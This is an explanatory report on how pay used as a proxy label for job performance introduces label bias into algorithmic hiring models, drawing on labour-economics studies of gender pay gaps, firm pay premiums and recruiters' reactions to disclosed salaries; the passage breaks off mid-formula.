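# Income as a Proxy for Job Performance in Algorithmic Hiring: Label Bias and Fairness

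## What a proxy label is and how hiring systems come to use one

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, score or rank candidates for jobs. More than 90% of companies now use some form of algorithmic screening in their first review of applicants, according to a World Economic Forum report cited in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*. To build many of these systems, a builder takes records of people from the past, picks one outcome in them, which machine-learning researchers call the label, and fits a statistical model that predicts that outcome for new people. Often the records don't include what the employer wants to know, so the builder uses a substitute that they do include, called a proxy label. Income is a tempting proxy label for hiring because nearly everyone who works has a figure for it, while few people have one for how well they do their job.

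Suppose a lift-repair company wants to rank 1,000 applicants by how well they would do the job. Its files contain the résumés of 400 past and present technicians and each one's pay in their third year, but no reliable record of which technicians were good.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) sets out how a builder makes a screener from such files. A manager can ask for "good workers" and leave it at that. The builder cannot, because the software needs a specific outcome to predict, so the builder settles on third-year pay. Next comes the choice of which facts from the résumé the model may use. Training is then a search for a formula f that turns each technician's résumé X into a number close to that technician's pay. A common method picks the f with the smallest sum of squared misses:

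Σ (payᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²

The builder runs f on the 1,000 new résumés. Each applicant's score is an estimate, in dollars, of what the company would pay them in year three. The company interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores. To test the model, the builder keeps 80 technicians out of the training data and compares f's estimates with their actual pay.

The builder had job performance in mind at the first step but did not use it in any later step, including the test. This is easy to miss. *AI for Hiring* (2025), a buying guide from the interview software vendor HireVue, lists five steps (collect data, combine sources, select an algorithm, train it, test and audit the model) but does not include choosing the outcome as a separate step. HireVue does advise buyers to check that a model predicts "what we set out to predict". The lift company's model could pass that check for pay without anyone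 learning whether it predicts job performance.

The target outcome, Y, is what the decision-maker wants to know about a person, in this case future job performance. The proxy label, Y′, is the recorded outcome that the builder uses in its place to train or test the model, in this case third-year pay. Pay is what a job pays per hour or year, while income also includes money from other sources, such as rent. A feature is a piece of information about an applicant that the model uses as input.

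If pay (Y′) and performance (Y) are on a common scale, Y′ − Y is the error in a person's label. Random label error, such as a payroll clerk's typos, is unrelated to the person's group or features. Label bias is error that differs systematically between groups or with features. For example, if the company pays technicians in its capital-city branch more for the same work, every résumé with a capital-city address has a label that is too high, and more data of the same kind will not average the error away.

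### Proxy labels and proxy features

The word "proxy" has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. Ana and Ben repair the same lifts equally well, but the company pays Ana $52,000 and Ben $58,000. Ana's résumé gives a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, and Ben's gives a postcode where few do.

The $6,000 gap is an error in the proxy label because the target outcomes are equal but the recorded outcomes are not. The postcode is a proxy feature, an input that reveals group membership. If the builder deletes the postcode, the labels are still $52,000 and $58,000. Replacing pay with a fair test of repair work would make the labels agree, but the postcode would remain an input and still reveal which group Ana probably belongs to.

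Much of the writing on hiring algorithms is about problems with the inputs. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) calls proxy features "sensitive attribute proxies" and gives names, spoken languages and the timbre of a voice as examples. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical employer whose algorithm recommends hiring 60 men and 40 women when undergraduate major is an input, and 50 of each when it is not.

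Pay can be a feature, as when an employer feeds applicants' last salaries into a model, or a label, as when an employer trains the model to predict salaries. Fabris and colleagues describe a synthetic IBM dataset on resignations in which income is one of the features and resignation is the label.

### Why performance goes unrecorded and pay does not

Job performance has several parts, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose one technician scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for repairs that last, while another scores 6 and 9. The first comes out ahead, 7.8 to 6.9, if speed gets 70% of the weight, but the second wins, 8.1 to 6.2, if durability does. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* makes the same point about police recruits, saying that the weights in a "productivity index" are critical to what the algorithm does.

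Performance also appears late. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, followed 10,765 insurance agents whom a large American carrier hired between 2022 and 2025. Insurance sales is about as favourable a case as one could ask for, since the carrier records the premiums each agent brings in. Even so, among agents who reached the carrier's first sales milestone, it took 122 days for 90% of them to get there, and Shafiq had to set aside 403 recent hires as too new to judge. The applicant profiles sat in one computer system and the sales records in another, and nobody had joined them. (Shafiq's company supplies the carrier's scoring software, so the study is a vendor's account of its own work.)

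An employer sees performance only for the people it hired, and this is the hardest gap to fill. Researchers call it the selective labels problem. Shafiq found that 28.0% of agents with insurance experience on their profiles reached the milestone, compared with 33.7% of those without. That comparison covers only hired agents, so it cannot show how the rejected applicants would have sold. Some builders fill the gap by counting every applicant who got no interview as a poor prospect. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) rejects this approach for confusing a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

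Pay avoids or reduces these problems. It is a single number, so nobody has to choose weights, and payroll records it from the first month. Salaries share a common scale across firms, unlike supervisor ratings, and commercial databases pool salary data from many organisations. Pay also partly addresses the problem of selective labels, because most rejected applicants go on to earn a salary elsewhere, and a system builder with outside data can look it up.

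### Where the errors come from

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to show how a label can differ from its target. In such a diagram, an arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. The diagram separates the construct that people care about, such as job performance, from the proxy that somebody recorded. The paper calls these Y* and Y, which correspond to Y and Y′ in this report. D stands for past decisions. The features X influenced those decisions, and so did context Z that a human could see but the model cannot, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. Arrows run from D to both the construct and the proxy, because a decision to hire somebody changes what happens to them afterwards.

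Guerdan and colleagues read five sources of error off this diagram.

| Source of error | In plain words | At the lift company |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from the thing wanted | Pay reflects more than repair skill |
| Intervention effects | The decision itself changes the outcome | New technicians get training that makes them better |
| Selective labels | Outcomes exist only for some people | Rejected applicants have no third-year pay at the company |
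| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the data over-represent them | Few technicians in the files came from outside the trade |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome | Interviewers hired calm people, and calm people also do better work |

Confounding is the least intuitive of these problems. Suppose calm people make better technicians, and interviewers hired applicants with thin résumés only when those applicants were unusually calm. The thin résumés in the files would then belong to unusually good technicians, and a model trained on those files would overrate thin résumés in general. Measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise in every prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as it does in hiring.

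Measurement error comes in several forms, some more harmful than others. Uniform error adds random noise to everyone's label, and with enough data a builder can still recover an unbiased estimate of the target. Class-dependent error affects good and poor performers at different rates, whatever their background. Suppose 70% of good technicians and 5% of poor ones earn above some "high pay" line. An applicant with a 60% chance of being good then has a 44% chance of high pay (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5%), and a model that accepts anyone above 50% turns that person down. The model can still rank applicants correctly, since a better chance of being good always means a better chance of high pay, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Feature-dependent error varies with the person's characteristics, and when the characteristic is race or gender it is also called group-dependent error. This is label bias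 in the sense defined above, and it can also put applicants in the wrong order.

Guerdan and colleagues separate measurement, which relates the record (here, pay) to the construct (job performance), from prediction, which estimates the record from the features. Held-out data can check the prediction but not the measurement, because the construct itself is not recorded. More testing therefore won't show the builder whether pay is a good proxy. A builder who trains on pay assumes, usually without writing it down, that pay and performance are the same thing. Researchers make this kind of assumption too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of predictions, and 66 of them treated the proxy and the target as equivalent.

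One way to expose the assumption is to suppose that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues call this thought experiment the Oracle Test. The lift company would know exactly what it was going to pay each applicant in year three, but it would still have to check whether the technicians it pays most are the ones who do the job best.

### How builders settle on a label

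Measurement textbooks teach researchers to define a concept, design a measure of it, and then collect data. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care and found that they worked in the opposite order, starting with the data they had and adjusting the target variable until it was good enough.

They weighed five things about a label: whether it captured the concept (its validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it required, and whether it would carry over to other institutions. They compromised most readily on validity. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance, and one went ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that predictive performance can be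 reported as a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

One participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart conditions, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to biomarkers already among the inputs. Another, working on a university admissions model, proposed predicting whether students' college grades would average above 3.0, because other teams had done so. A third gave up a richer measure of student engagement after engineers and product managers distrusted it, and went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data". Samir Passi and Solon Barocas had earlier spent eighteen months with a corporate data science team, which repeatedly redefined its prediction task as it learned which data existed and which outcomes it could predict.

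The interviewees did not always choose the convenient option. One of the 15 dropped a model for coeliac disease after realising that the patients with test results were those who already looked ill to a doctor, which is the selective labels problem again. The interviews cannot establish how common any of this is among builders of hiring software, because all 15 people were recruited through the researchers' own contacts and none was interviewed about hiring. But if those builders work in a similar way, pay is the sort of label they would choose. It does well on cost, simplicity and portability, and the job titles on a résumé should predict it fairly well. Its weakness is validity, the criterion that interviewees compromised on most readily.

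### Whether any hiring system trains on pay

There appears to be no public record of a deployed hiring system trained on pay. Fabris and colleagues list 20 datasets that researchers use to study fairness in hiring algorithms. The labels include callbacks, job offers, ratings of video interviews and clicks on job adverts. None is recorded as pay, though three are marked unknown. Only one dataset, from Walmart, has ratings of employees' performance. Pin, a recruiting-software company, says the usual outcomes used for training are hiring decisions, time to become productive, performance reviews and retention at 12 months.

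Where pay appears in vendors' documents, it is used for another purpose. Garg and Wang (2022), in *System, Method, and Computer Program for Processing Compensation Data*, a patent application assigned to the hiring-software company Eightfold AI, describe software that selects matching candidates and then retrieves salary data to help shape the offers. Some screening systems use no later outcome at all. The models in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) score each CV from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description, and that fit stands in for performance.

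Patents and company blogs are weak evidence of what firms do in private, and an employer could train a model on its own payroll without telling anyone. Our current knowledge of pay as a measure of people comes mainly from research and from human practice, such as recruiters who treat a salary as a sign of quality.

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* uses AI to infer personality traits from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates and finds that the traits predict pay and career advancement, among other things. Another abstract from the same project, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, reports that the traits predict starting pay and suggests that firms could widely adopt the measure in hiring and promotion. In slides on the work, Niessner (2025) says that the researchers assess predictive power and do not advocate screening applicants this way. An employer who read only that abstract could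 easily mistake a forecast of pay for a forecast of performance.

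## What pay measures besides job performance

Economists usually work with the logarithm of pay, because effects that multiply a salary then add up, and a small difference is roughly a percentage. On that scale one can write a worker's annual pay as a sum:

log(annual pay) = productivity + hours + occupation + region + seniority + firm pay premium + bargaining + compensation for bad conditions + discrimination + chance

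Productivity, the amount a worker adds to the employer's output per hour, is the term closest to job performance. A developer who trains a model on pay wants to predict productivity, but the label is total pay. Suppose two technicians repair lifts equally well. One works for a firm that pays everybody 10% above the going rate, has received seniority raises worth 8%, and negotiated another 3% when hired. The other has none of these advantages. The first technician's label is about 22% higher.

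The terms overlap, so the sum divides up pay without separating its causes. An employer who promotes someone for good work moves them into a better-paid occupation, so part of the occupation term reflects performance. Discrimination can lower a person's pay directly, or it can keep them out of a well-paying firm, in which case its effect is counted in the firm pay premium.

### The parts of the sum

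Annual pay depends partly on hours worked. *Firms and the Gender Wage Gap* (Palladino, Bertheau and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50.6% of women and 11.6% of men in the Dutch private sector work part-time, compared with 6.4% and 1.7% in Portugal. Dividing pay by hours removes this effect only if the hours are accurate. When Gallen (2023), in *Motherhood and the Gender Productivity Gap*, replaced Denmark's rough brackets of weekly hours with monthly reports from employers, the measured gap between men's and women's pay shrank from 16% to 10%.

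Pay often depends more on occupation than on how well someone does the job. An ordinary lawyer, for example, usually earns more than an excellent lift technician. Men and women also tend to hold different jobs. In Gallen's data, Danish women earned roughly 17% less than men of the same age who worked the same hours. The gap was 14% among people who also had the same experience, occupation and industry, and just under 12% among people in the same occupation at the same firm.

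Pay levels differ by region, as at the lift company's capital-city branch. This produces label bias by race or ethnicity wherever a group lives mostly in low-paying regions. Pay also rises with seniority, or years of service, which favours older workers and works against anyone who has changed employers or taken time out to raise children.

The firm pay premium is how much more or less an employer pays its staff than they would earn elsewhere. Bargaining is the extra pay a worker gets by negotiating. Gallen cites a survey by Linda Babcock and Sara Laschever in which women were 50 percentage points less likely than men to negotiate a starting salary.

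Employers may have to pay extra for danger, night shifts or long hours, and they can pay less for jobs with attractive conditions. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that women in call centres would accept lower wages to avoid schedules set at short notice. When income is used as the performance label, a worker who accepts lower pay for this reason gets a lower label for the same work.

Economists call it taste-based discrimination when an employer pays members of a group less out of dislike for the group, and statistical discrimination when an employer pays a person less because of what is typical of their group, such as being more likely to take parental leave. The remaining differences in pay come from chance, such as a vacancy that opened in the right month. If chance affects all groups equally, it adds only random error to the label.

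### Pay and performance ratings inside firms

Personnel records can show both a person's pay and a supervisor's opinion of their work. In *Experience, Performance, and Earnings* (1980), Medoff and Abraham compared the two for white men in managerial and professional jobs at two large American manufacturers. Company A had 4,788 of these men, and Company B had either 2,841 or 2,481, since two of the paper's tables disagree. Each job had a grade that reflected its importance and difficulty. Medoff and Abraham compared men within the same grade because "good" work means different things in junior and senior jobs.

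Within a grade, men with better ratings earned slightly more. At Company A, an "outstanding" man earned about 2.5% more than a "good" one with the same education and experience, while the first ten years of service added about 8% to pay. Controlling for ratings barely changed the reward for service, though it should have shrunk the reward if long-serving men earned more because they had become better at the job. Ratings also added little to a prediction of salary. Schooling, experience, region and grade accounted for 74.1% of the variation in salary at Company A, and adding ratings raised this to 74.7%. At Company B, the figure rose from 84.9% to 85.1%.

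These small increases understate the link between pay and performance, because the formula already includes grade, and some men reach a higher grade by doing well. Gibbs (1995) found evidence in *Incentive compensation in a corporate hierarchy* that promotions at one firm sorted employees by ability, and that rewards within a job were stronger than earlier studies had implied. Promotion also complicates comparisons within a grade, since the men who have been there longest may be those the company passed over. Medoff and Abraham accept this but argue that it cannot explain why the reward for length of service stayed the same once they added performance ratings. They reached a similar conclusion at another large corporation in *Are Those Paid More Really More Productive?* (1981), partly by following the same employees over time.

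*Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers* (2017) uses a much larger set of records, covering about 91,000 employees at two American and four European companies between 1969 and 2011. Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel adjusted both pay and performance ratings for experience, education, sex, race and calendar year, then correlated the two. Among employees with 16 to 30 years of experience, the correlation between rating and total pay in the same year was between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on the firm. Among those with 15 years or less, it was between 0.10 and 0.30. Squaring these correlations shows that ratings and pay shared between 1% and 16% of their remaining variation.

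Pay and ratings were positively correlated in all six firms, so pay carries some information about performance. How much is hard to say, because ratings are poor measures of performance. Supervisors typically gave more than 95% of their ratings at three points on the scale, and Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors vary widely in how they rate similar workers. Such random error weakens a correlation. If half of the variation in ratings were noise, an observed correlation of 0.30 would imply a correlation of about 0.42 between pay and true performance. But there is also reason to think the observed correlations are too high. At Medoff and Abraham's Company B, supervisors based their salary recommendations on the ratings, so a supervisor who overrated a friend would also have raised the friend's pay. Pay and ratings would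 then agree even though neither accurately measured the friend's performance.

A hiring model needs to predict future performance, but in most of the six firms, base pay was more closely related to current and past ratings than to later ones. For experienced staff, its correlation with ratings from two or three years earlier could be 0.05 higher than its correlation with ratings two or three years later. Bonuses were especially changeable. In the five firms that recorded them separately, bonus growth in one year had a correlation of between −0.27 and −0.46 with growth in the next, so a jump tended to reverse. Bonuses drawn at random each year would give a correlation of −0.5. Some jumps may reward a really good year, but a label that includes a single year's bonus will contain a lot of temporary variation.

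Frederiksen and colleagues also dispute how Medoff and Abraham read the ratings. Average ratings rose with experience at the Italian bank and fell with it at one of the American firms. Experience is unlikely to make people better at their work in one company and worse in the other. Frederiksen and colleagues think supervisors judge employees against others with similar experience. If so, we cannot use ratings to tell whether a manager with 20 years' service does better work than a newcomer, and seniority pay could partly reward skill after all.

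Joshi, Son and Roh (2015), in *When can women close the gap?*, combined 93 results on men's and women's performance ratings, covering 95,882 people, and 97 results on their rewards (salaries, bonuses and promotions), covering 378,850. Men were ahead by 0.04 standard deviations in ratings and 0.56 in rewards. If both followed a bell curve, the average man would have a better rating than 52% of women and better rewards than 71% of them. Differences in ratings did not explain the differences in rewards.

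Employers did not necessarily underpay women by the whole difference. Supervisors usually rate people against the standard for their own job, so men's larger share of senior posts would raise their average salary but not their average rating. Joshi's own interpretation, in an account published by Penn State, is that employers systematically underrewarded women who performed about as well as men in similar jobs.

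### Comparing pay with output in Denmark

The same prejudice may affect a supervisor's ratings and decisions about pay. Gallen avoided relying on supervisors' opinions by using firms' output. Nobody records how much each employee adds to that output, but Danish registers show who works at each firm, and the firm's accounts show what it produced. Comparing the output of otherwise similar firms with different shares of women gives an estimate of women's productivity relative to men's.

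Gallen began with a formula for men's earnings based on age, experience, education, occupation and hours. The formula gives every worker, male or female, the earnings of a man with the same characteristics. Adding these up across a firm's men gives its amount of male labour, L_M, and adding them up across its women gives L_F. The firm's total labour is then

L = L_M + βL_F

where β is the productivity of a unit of women's labour relative to a unit of men's. A production function, F, relates this labour and the firm's capital, K, to its value added, which is revenue minus the cost of materials and other bought-in inputs:

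value added = A × F(L_M + βL_F, K)

A stands for everything else that makes a firm efficient. The estimate of β is the value that best fits the firms' accounts. Suppose two firms have the same capital, the same A and 100 units of labour each. One employs only men, and the other gets half of its units from women. If the mixed firm produces as much as it would with 96 units of men's labour, then 50 + 50β = 96, and β is 0.92.

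Gallen's estimate from 852,729 yearly records of private firms was also 0.92, meaning that women produced about 8% less than men with the same recorded characteristics. After similar adjustments, the pay gap was 12%, so productivity accounted for almost two-thirds of it. With the better records of hours that began in 2008, the productivity gap was 6% and the pay gap 10%, and with the most detailed controls they were 4% and 8%, so productivity accounted for only half of the pay gap.

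The averages hide a sharp difference between mothers and women without children. In this table, men's pay and men's productivity are both 1.

| Industry | Mothers: pay | Mothers: productivity | No children: pay | No children: productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| Construction | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| Manufacturing | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
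| Wholesale and retail | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Other services | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Real estate and business services | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.08 |

Mothers' pay was close to their productivity in every industry except construction. Women without children earned less than men in all six industries, although they produced at least as much. A productivity estimate as high as 1.23 is hard to take literally, and Gallen concludes only that these women are as productive as men, if not more so.

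In most industries, mothers had a larger pay gap than women without children, but mothers' pay roughly matched what they produced in their jobs. Women without children were paid much less than their work was worth. Someone building a hiring algorithm who judged label bias by the size of the pay gap would therefore correct the labels for mothers, when the labels for women without children were the ones that understated performance.

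Gallen's preferred explanation for why employers pay women without children less than they produce is that employers set pay with several years in mind and expect some of these women to become mothers. In Denmark the probability of having a child at age 30 is 13.8%, and Gallen calculates that an employer who fixed pay for four years would therefore offer a 28-year-old woman about 7% less than a man. Consistent with this explanation, women who had a child within the next three years were paid further below their productivity than other women without children. The shortfall was similar for women who only resembled future mothers in their recorded characteristics, and Gallen found no clear shortfall for women who never had children. The shortfall was also larger in occupations where people stay with one employer for a long time. But women who plan to have children might also avoid asking for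 a raise, and the estimates are not precise enough to rule this out. If employers are guessing who will become a mother, a model trained on their payroll would learn those guesses as if they were facts about the women's work.

### How far the Danish result can be trusted

Because Gallen's method compares firms, β will be too low if women tend to work at firms that are inefficient for other reasons. Gallen found almost no difference between the pay premiums of the firms where men and women in the sample worked, and using firms' investment as a sign of hidden efficiency changed the results little. However, mothers seem to move to lower-paying firms after a first birth. When Gallen assumed that mothers' firms were 5% less efficient, which is probably an exaggeration, mothers' relative productivity rose from 0.81 to 0.90. Mothers would then also be earning less than they produced, so their pay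 closely matches their output only if they do not sort much into less efficient firms.

Hours worked remain a weak point even in the better data. The register records salaried staff as working 37 hours a week unless they log overtime, so if men do more unrecorded work in the evenings, they will look more productive per hour than they are. The data also leave out the public sector, where many Danish women work. And β is a group average, so it cannot show whether the better performer of two women earns more than the other.

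A more important problem for hiring is that the method measures what people produce in their current jobs, while an employer choosing among applicants wants to know what they would produce in a different job. Gallen imagines an accounting firm that never promotes mothers from checking accounts to the senior role of recruiting clients. The mothers' pay would match their output, but the firm would still be discriminating against them.

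The errors can also favour women. In low-skilled manual jobs, Gallen estimated that women with children were 57% as productive as men and women without children 74% as productive, but both groups earned about 87% as much as men. Union contracts have the most influence on wages in these jobs, and Gallen suggests that they may explain why pay there is so weakly related to productivity.

### Evidence on race

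Much less of this work concerns race. Medoff and Abraham studied only white men, and the Danish estimates do not separate workers by race. Castilla observed in *Gender Race and Meritocracy* (2008) that the few recent studies of pay and careers inside organisations had ignored performance evaluations.

Judith Hellerstein and colleagues (1999), whose study gave Gallen the idea of comparing relative pay with relative productivity, examined American manufacturing in 1990, with Black workers as one of their categories. Gallen reports that pay differences matched productivity differences for every characteristic they examined except gender. Taken at face value, this means a pay label would have had little racial bias as a measure of output in those plants. But the evidence covers one sector more than 30 years ago, and it has the same weakness as the result for Danish mothers. If an employer kept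 Black workers away from the best machines, their output and pay could fall together and still match.

### Employers that pay everyone more

A high salary can come from a good worker or from a generous employer. Economists separate the two by following people who change jobs. Suppose technicians who move from firm A to firm B gain 8%, and those who move from B to A lose 8%. They took their skills with them, so the 8% belongs to the firms. John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis turned this idea into a model in 1999:

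log(hourly wage) = worker's part + firm's part + effects of age and year + remainder

The worker's part of the wage stays the same across employers. It is closer to a measure of performance than the raw wage, but it would also reflect lasting bargaining skill or discrimination the person faces at every employer.

Palladino and colleagues fitted this model separately to men and women in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and the US state of Washington. They used records of private-sector employees aged 25 to 55, covering 2010 to 2019 for most countries. The separate models have no common zero point, so for most countries the researchers set the average premium at the least productive firms to zero for both sexes. They chose these firms because they have little surplus to share with employees.

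Women can end up with lower premiums in two ways. They may work for firms that pay everyone less, which economists call sorting, or they may get a smaller premium than men at the same firm, which they call pay-setting. The calculation is

men's average premium − women's average premium = pay-setting + sorting

Pay-setting is the difference between men's and women's premiums at the firms where men work. Sorting is the difference between women's premiums at those firms and their premiums at the firms where women work.

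Firm premiums accounted for 10% to 30% of the gender gap in hourly wages. The share was about 15% in Denmark, Sweden and Finland, and about 30% in Germany, Hungary and Washington. In most countries, sorting contributed more than pay-setting, and it accounted for about 20% of the whole wage gap in Germany and Washington. Pay-setting made up nearly all of the firms' contribution in Hungary, but less than 1% of the whole gap in the Netherlands.

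Sorting increased with age in most countries, as men moved to better-paying employers and women tended not to. Working time seems to be part of the reason, since the quarter of firms with the most part-time work paid premiums almost 10% lower than the quarter with the least. When a firm became more productive, its women's premiums rose on average 89% as much as its men's.

These estimates assume that a firm raises the pay of all its men, or all its women, by the same percentage, and that people do not change jobs because they suit one particular employer unusually well. The pay-setting estimate also depends on the choice of zero point, and a different choice brought the firms' share of the gap below 10% in France and Sweden. Including public-sector and non-profit jobs increased the estimate of sorting in five of the seven countries where Palladino and colleagues could check.

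Which of these pay differences enter a label depends on where the label comes from. Payroll data from one company exclude differences between firms but include those between men and women within the company, while salary data pooled from many employers include both. A firm that pays a high premium may well be productive, but applicants who leave it do not bring its equipment or customers with them.

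### How tightly competition ties pay to productivity

The argument for using pay to measure performance is that employers compete for workers. Suppose a technician contributes $80,000 a year to a firm's value added and earns $60,000. A rival could offer $70,000 and still profit, and the bidding would continue until pay came close to $80,000. An employer who underpaid women would lose them to one who did not. The match between Danish mothers' pay and productivity supports this view, as does the American manufacturing study for every characteristic except gender. Gallen also cites research by Ghazala Azmat and Rosa Ferrer, who found that hours billed and new clients brought in largely explained the earnings gap between male and female lawyers.

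But rivals can bid up the technician's pay only if they can tell how good the technician is and the technician is willing to move. If women have fewer outside offers, or are less ready to leave over pay, an employer can keep more of what they produce. Palladino and colleagues reasoned that the gender pay gap inside firms should then be wider at high-paying firms, where there is more to share, and they found this everywhere except in Germany. Firm premiums are also hard to explain under the competitive view, because with full competition the same person would earn the same at any firm unless working conditions differed. Differences in conditions explain some of the premiums. In most of the countries with suitable data, firms with longer hours paid higher premiums, to women as much as to men.

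The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for competition is mostly about averages. Competition can keep pay close to productivity across a large group or a whole career, even if one person's pay in a given year is far from their productivity. A training label is one person's pay, often in one year, and correlations of 0.10 to 0.40 between pay and ratings suggest that the gap for individuals is wide.

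Taking pay decisions away from managers would not be enough either. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cody Cook and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million rideshare drivers, whose pay is set by an algorithm. According to Gallen's summary, women still earned 7% less than men, and differences in the drivers' choices and experience explained the gap. Whether a gap like this is an error in the label depends on what the employer wants to know. Most employers would count it as performance when a driver earns more because experience has taught them where to find passengers. But if a driver earns less because they prefer not to work late on Saturdays, the lower pay is not evidence of how well they drive.

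## Recruiters, visas and admissions: where pay is already used to judge people

*Salary History and Employer Demand* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2021) cites surveys suggesting that up to 43% of American applicants are asked about their current pay during a job search, most often on the application form. Pay reflects more than the quality of an applicant's work. A recruiter can allow for this by deciding how much weight to give pay alongside other information, but a model trained on pay can't discount it in the same way, because pay is the outcome it is trained to predict.

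### An experiment with 256 recruiters

To find out what recruiters infer from a salary, Agan and colleagues posed as a company hiring a software engineer. They hired 256 professional recruiters in the United States through an online outsourcing platform and paid them their usual hourly rates (about $44 on average), plus a bonus that depended on their recommendations. Each recruiter reviewed eight applications, for a total of 2,048. The recruiters did not know that the company and the applicants were fictitious.

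The applications were based on 32 invented biographies, and each recruiter saw four men and four women. All applicants had a degree in computer science and were a few years out of college. They had worked for large employers of software engineers, where median pay ranged from $73,000 at General Dynamics to $126,000 at Oracle.

The researchers randomly varied whether the form asked for a current salary, whether the applicant gave one, and how high it was. They set each salary near the 25th or 75th percentile of what the applicant's current employer paid for that job and location. They then gave women 85% of what men received at the same company and location, roughly matching the gap they had found among computing workers in census data. They did not give the men stronger qualifications to match their higher pay, so the male premium was a group-linked error of known size in the pay figures.

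Each recruiter said whether to call the applicant back for an interview and proposed a take-it-or-leave-it salary. The recruiter also named the highest salary the company should accept if the applicant made the first demand. Agan and colleagues use this figure, which economists call willingness to pay, to measure how good the recruiter thinks the applicant is. Finally, recruiters estimated the salary the applicant would have a 50% chance of accepting, which serves as a measure of the best competing offer.

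Recruiters thought less of applicants who didn't disclose their salaries, treating them roughly like people at the 25th percentile of pay in their firms. Disclosing a salary raised the amount recruiters were willing to pay by about $9,700 for men and $4,000 for women. The increase may have been smaller for women because recruiters knew that women are more reluctant to disclose, whatever they earn. In the researchers' survey of about 1,000 American workers, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men to disclose a salary without being asked.

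### Which dollars the recruiters believed

When applicants disclosed their salary, each extra dollar raised recruiters' willingness to pay by $0.65, their salary offer by $0.68 and the competing offer they expected by $0.77. Recruiters therefore treated pay as a sign of quality, but as a stronger sign of what other employers would offer.

Because the researchers had built the salaries themselves, they could split each one into parts:

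disclosed salary = overall average + firm's part + gender's part + standing within the firm

They then estimated the effect of an extra dollar from each part.

| Where the extra dollar came from | Willingness to pay | Expected competing offer | Salary offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-paying firm | $0.64 | $0.77 | $0.68 |
| High standing within the firm | $0.70 | $0.79 | $0.73 |
| The male pay premium | $0.42 | $0.62 | $0.48 |

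A dollar of male premium raised recruiters' willingness to pay by about a third less than a dollar from either of the other sources, a statistically significant difference. Agan and colleagues conclude that recruiters expect some men to be overpaid and partly adjust for it. Recruiters did not make a similar adjustment for candidates from high-paying firms, even though workers don't keep the firm's pay premium when they change jobs. They may have thought that firms that pay well can also choose better engineers.

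The evidence for the male discount is less settled than the table suggests. The discount appears in the 2021 working paper and again in a June 2023 draft by Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023). By February 2024, the wording had changed in the abstract of a revised version of Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2022), which was first issued as an Upjohn Institute working paper. In the abstract of the article published in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in July 2025, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) report that extra dollars had similar effects for men and women, and they do not mention the male premium.

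The two statements are compatible because they concern different things. In the 2021 data, an extra dollar of salary raised willingness to pay by $0.67 if a man disclosed it and $0.68 if a woman did. These figures compare better-paid men with worse-paid men, and better-paid women with worse-paid women. The $0.42 figure concerns the part of the salary that men received for being men.

But the $0.42 could also be small for a reason other than doubt. A recruiter who sees a man's name may assume that he is well paid and value him accordingly, and so may have already counted the male premium before seeing his salary. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that such anticipation pushes the estimate towards zero. The raw averages fit this explanation fairly well. Recruiters were willing to pay $3,807 more for men than for women when neither disclosed their salaries, and $9,903 more when both did. The $0.42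 comes from the increase in the gap, about $6,100, and leaves out the initial $3,807. (Some of that initial gap may be due to chance differences between the former employers on the men's and women's résumés.) If this explanation is right, recruiters who saw the salaries counted much more than $0.42 of each dollar of the male premium.

Either way, a model trained on pay compares poorly with the recruiters. Its label includes the full male premium, and nothing in the training distinguishes that premium from pay a worker earned by being good at the job. The builder would have to know about the premium and deliberately remove it, whereas the recruiters, at best, removed part of it without being told to.

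It is unknown whether the recruiters' judgements were right, because the applicants were fictitious. Real employers seldom check such judgements either. In a 2019 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, cited by Agan and colleagues, 77% of employers did not regularly measure the quality of the people they hired. Recruiters can therefore hold mistaken beliefs about pay for years without finding out.

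### Why higher pay brought better offers and fewer callbacks

Recruiters offered more money to applicants who disclosed high pay but were less likely to recommend interviewing them. Among applicants who disclosed more than $70,000, each extra $10,000 lowered the chance of a callback by 4 percentage points. Of the applicants who did not disclose their pay, 64% got a callback.

Agan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of what a callback is worth. Let v be the applicant's value to the employer, s the salary offered, o the best competing offer and c the cost of a callback. The applicant accepts if s is greater than o, so the employer should call back when

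probability that s > o × (v − s) > c

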